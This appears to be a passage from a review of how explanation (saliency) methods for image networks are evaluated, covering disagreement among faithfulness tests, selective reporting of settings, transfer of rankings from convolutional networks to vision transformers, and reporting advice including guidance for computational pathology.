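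A faithfulness score may not need to fall when the network's weights are disturbed. MetaQuantus computes a new map for the disturbed network, and a good method might explain that network as accurately as the original. A low mark on this part of MetaQuantus is therefore stronger evidence against a localisation test than against a faithfulness test such as removal.

### How to pick a winner

The tests disagree so much that an author can usually find one that ranks a favoured method first. At least six of LATEC's 17 methods came first on one or more of the 11 faithfulness tests for images. LRP came first on sufficiency, which checks whether images with similar maps get the same prediction, but 11th or lower on the other ten. Klein's group warn that sufficiency works poorly on ImageNet, because a sample of 50 or 100 images from 1,000 classes rarely contains several with the same label.

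Settings add to the choice. Two removal orders, two fill-ins and two patch sizes make eight versions of one removal test. If ten methods were equally good and the versions were independent, the chance that a given method would win at least one of them would be

$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%$

Real versions are correlated, which lowers the chance, but authors can also choose the network, the images and the layer.

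Processing a method's maps can change its scores on some tests much more than on others. When Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred SmoothGrad's maps, its ROAD score improved from 0.447 to 0.185, which moved it from last to third among the eight methods. Its average drop fell from 97% to 49%, but its pointing game score barely changed.

An author can do this unintentionally by adjusting the settings until the results look sensible. A simple safeguard is to fix the settings before looking at the ranking. Klein's group tuned some of their tests, for example when a test gave nearly all methods the same score, but finished tuning before analysing any rankings.

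### From convolutional networks to transformers

Most of the results in earlier sections come from convolutional networks and may not hold for vision transformers. Klein and colleagues report that rankings mostly carry over, with class activation maps and LRP as the main exceptions. Their average ranks for image faithfulness correlate at about 0.7 between the two kinds of network, across the 14 methods that work on both. Expected gradients ranked first on both, but Grad-CAM++ fell from 4th on convolutional networks to 11th on transformers. LRP's drop is hard to interpret because Klein and colleagues used different propagation rules on transformers.

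A newer benchmark, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026), is less encouraging, concluding that rankings "transfer only weakly and partially". On one of its scores, Grad-CAM++ had the lowest value among eight methods on ResNet-50 and the highest on the transformer ViT-B/16. The ranking of those eight methods on ResNet-50 has a correlation of −0.21 with the ranking on ViT-B/16 but 0.67 with the ranking on Swin-B, another transformer, so the difference isn't simply between convolutional networks and transformers. LATEC could easily have missed this, since it used only one transformer design for images and averaged over many tests.

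In the same benchmark, the pointing game with bounding boxes badly overstated how well the methods located objects. The benchmark instead uses the share of a map's heat that falls inside the object's exact outline, a measure on which a random map scores 0.18.

A test's weaknesses seem to carry over from one network to another better than its rankings of explanation methods do. MetaQuantus gave similar results for four localisation tests on a ResNet and two transformers, and the pointing game did poorly on all three networks. Someone using a new transformer can therefore rely on older work for warnings about a test, but should rerun any comparison of explanation methods.

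### Advice on reporting

Tomsett's group recommend showing how scores vary between images, trying each reasonable version of a test, and looking for ways to trick it. Klein's group recommend ranking the methods on many tests that work in different ways, then reporting the standard deviation of each method's ranks alongside the average, which alone would hide disagreement between tests. But several of LATEC's tests remove pixels in small steps and produce similar rankings, so the average still gives extra weight to that design.

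Vandersmissen and Oramas advise against using the pointing game at all. They also suggest that deletion with a blurred fill-in may be an acceptable substitute for the slower ROAD test because the two are highly correlated. That correlation was calculated across images, so it doesn't show that both tests would rank the same explanation method highest.

Innani, You and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent advice for a single field in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, which covers networks that analyse scanned tissue slides. They ask researchers to report the propagation rules for LRP, and the baseline and number of steps for integrated gradients. They also ask for at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based map, with a description of where the maps disagree. In their view, agreement between methods strengthens the evidence, and disagreement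 is a reason for a pathologist to look at the case.

Innani and colleagues also want the evidence to match the risk. A heatmap may be enough for a tool that only pre-screens slides, while a moderate-risk tool should come with faithfulness scores. A high-risk tool should have several explanation methods and checks across hospitals. The field has no shared benchmark for explanations, and regulators don't say what evidence is sufficient, so the group calls for a benchmark and a standard reporting template.

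This advice is more specific about explanation methods than about the tests. It lists insertion, deletion and ROAR as alternative checks of faithfulness, although they can rank methods differently. It sensibly warns against filling removed regions with solid colours, which don't look like tissue, but its list of details to report leaves out the fill and the patch size. Both matter when comparing the two maps it recommends, Grad-CAM and occlusion. Removing whole patches to test which map is more faithful will tend to favour occlusion, because occlusion maps are also made by covering patches.
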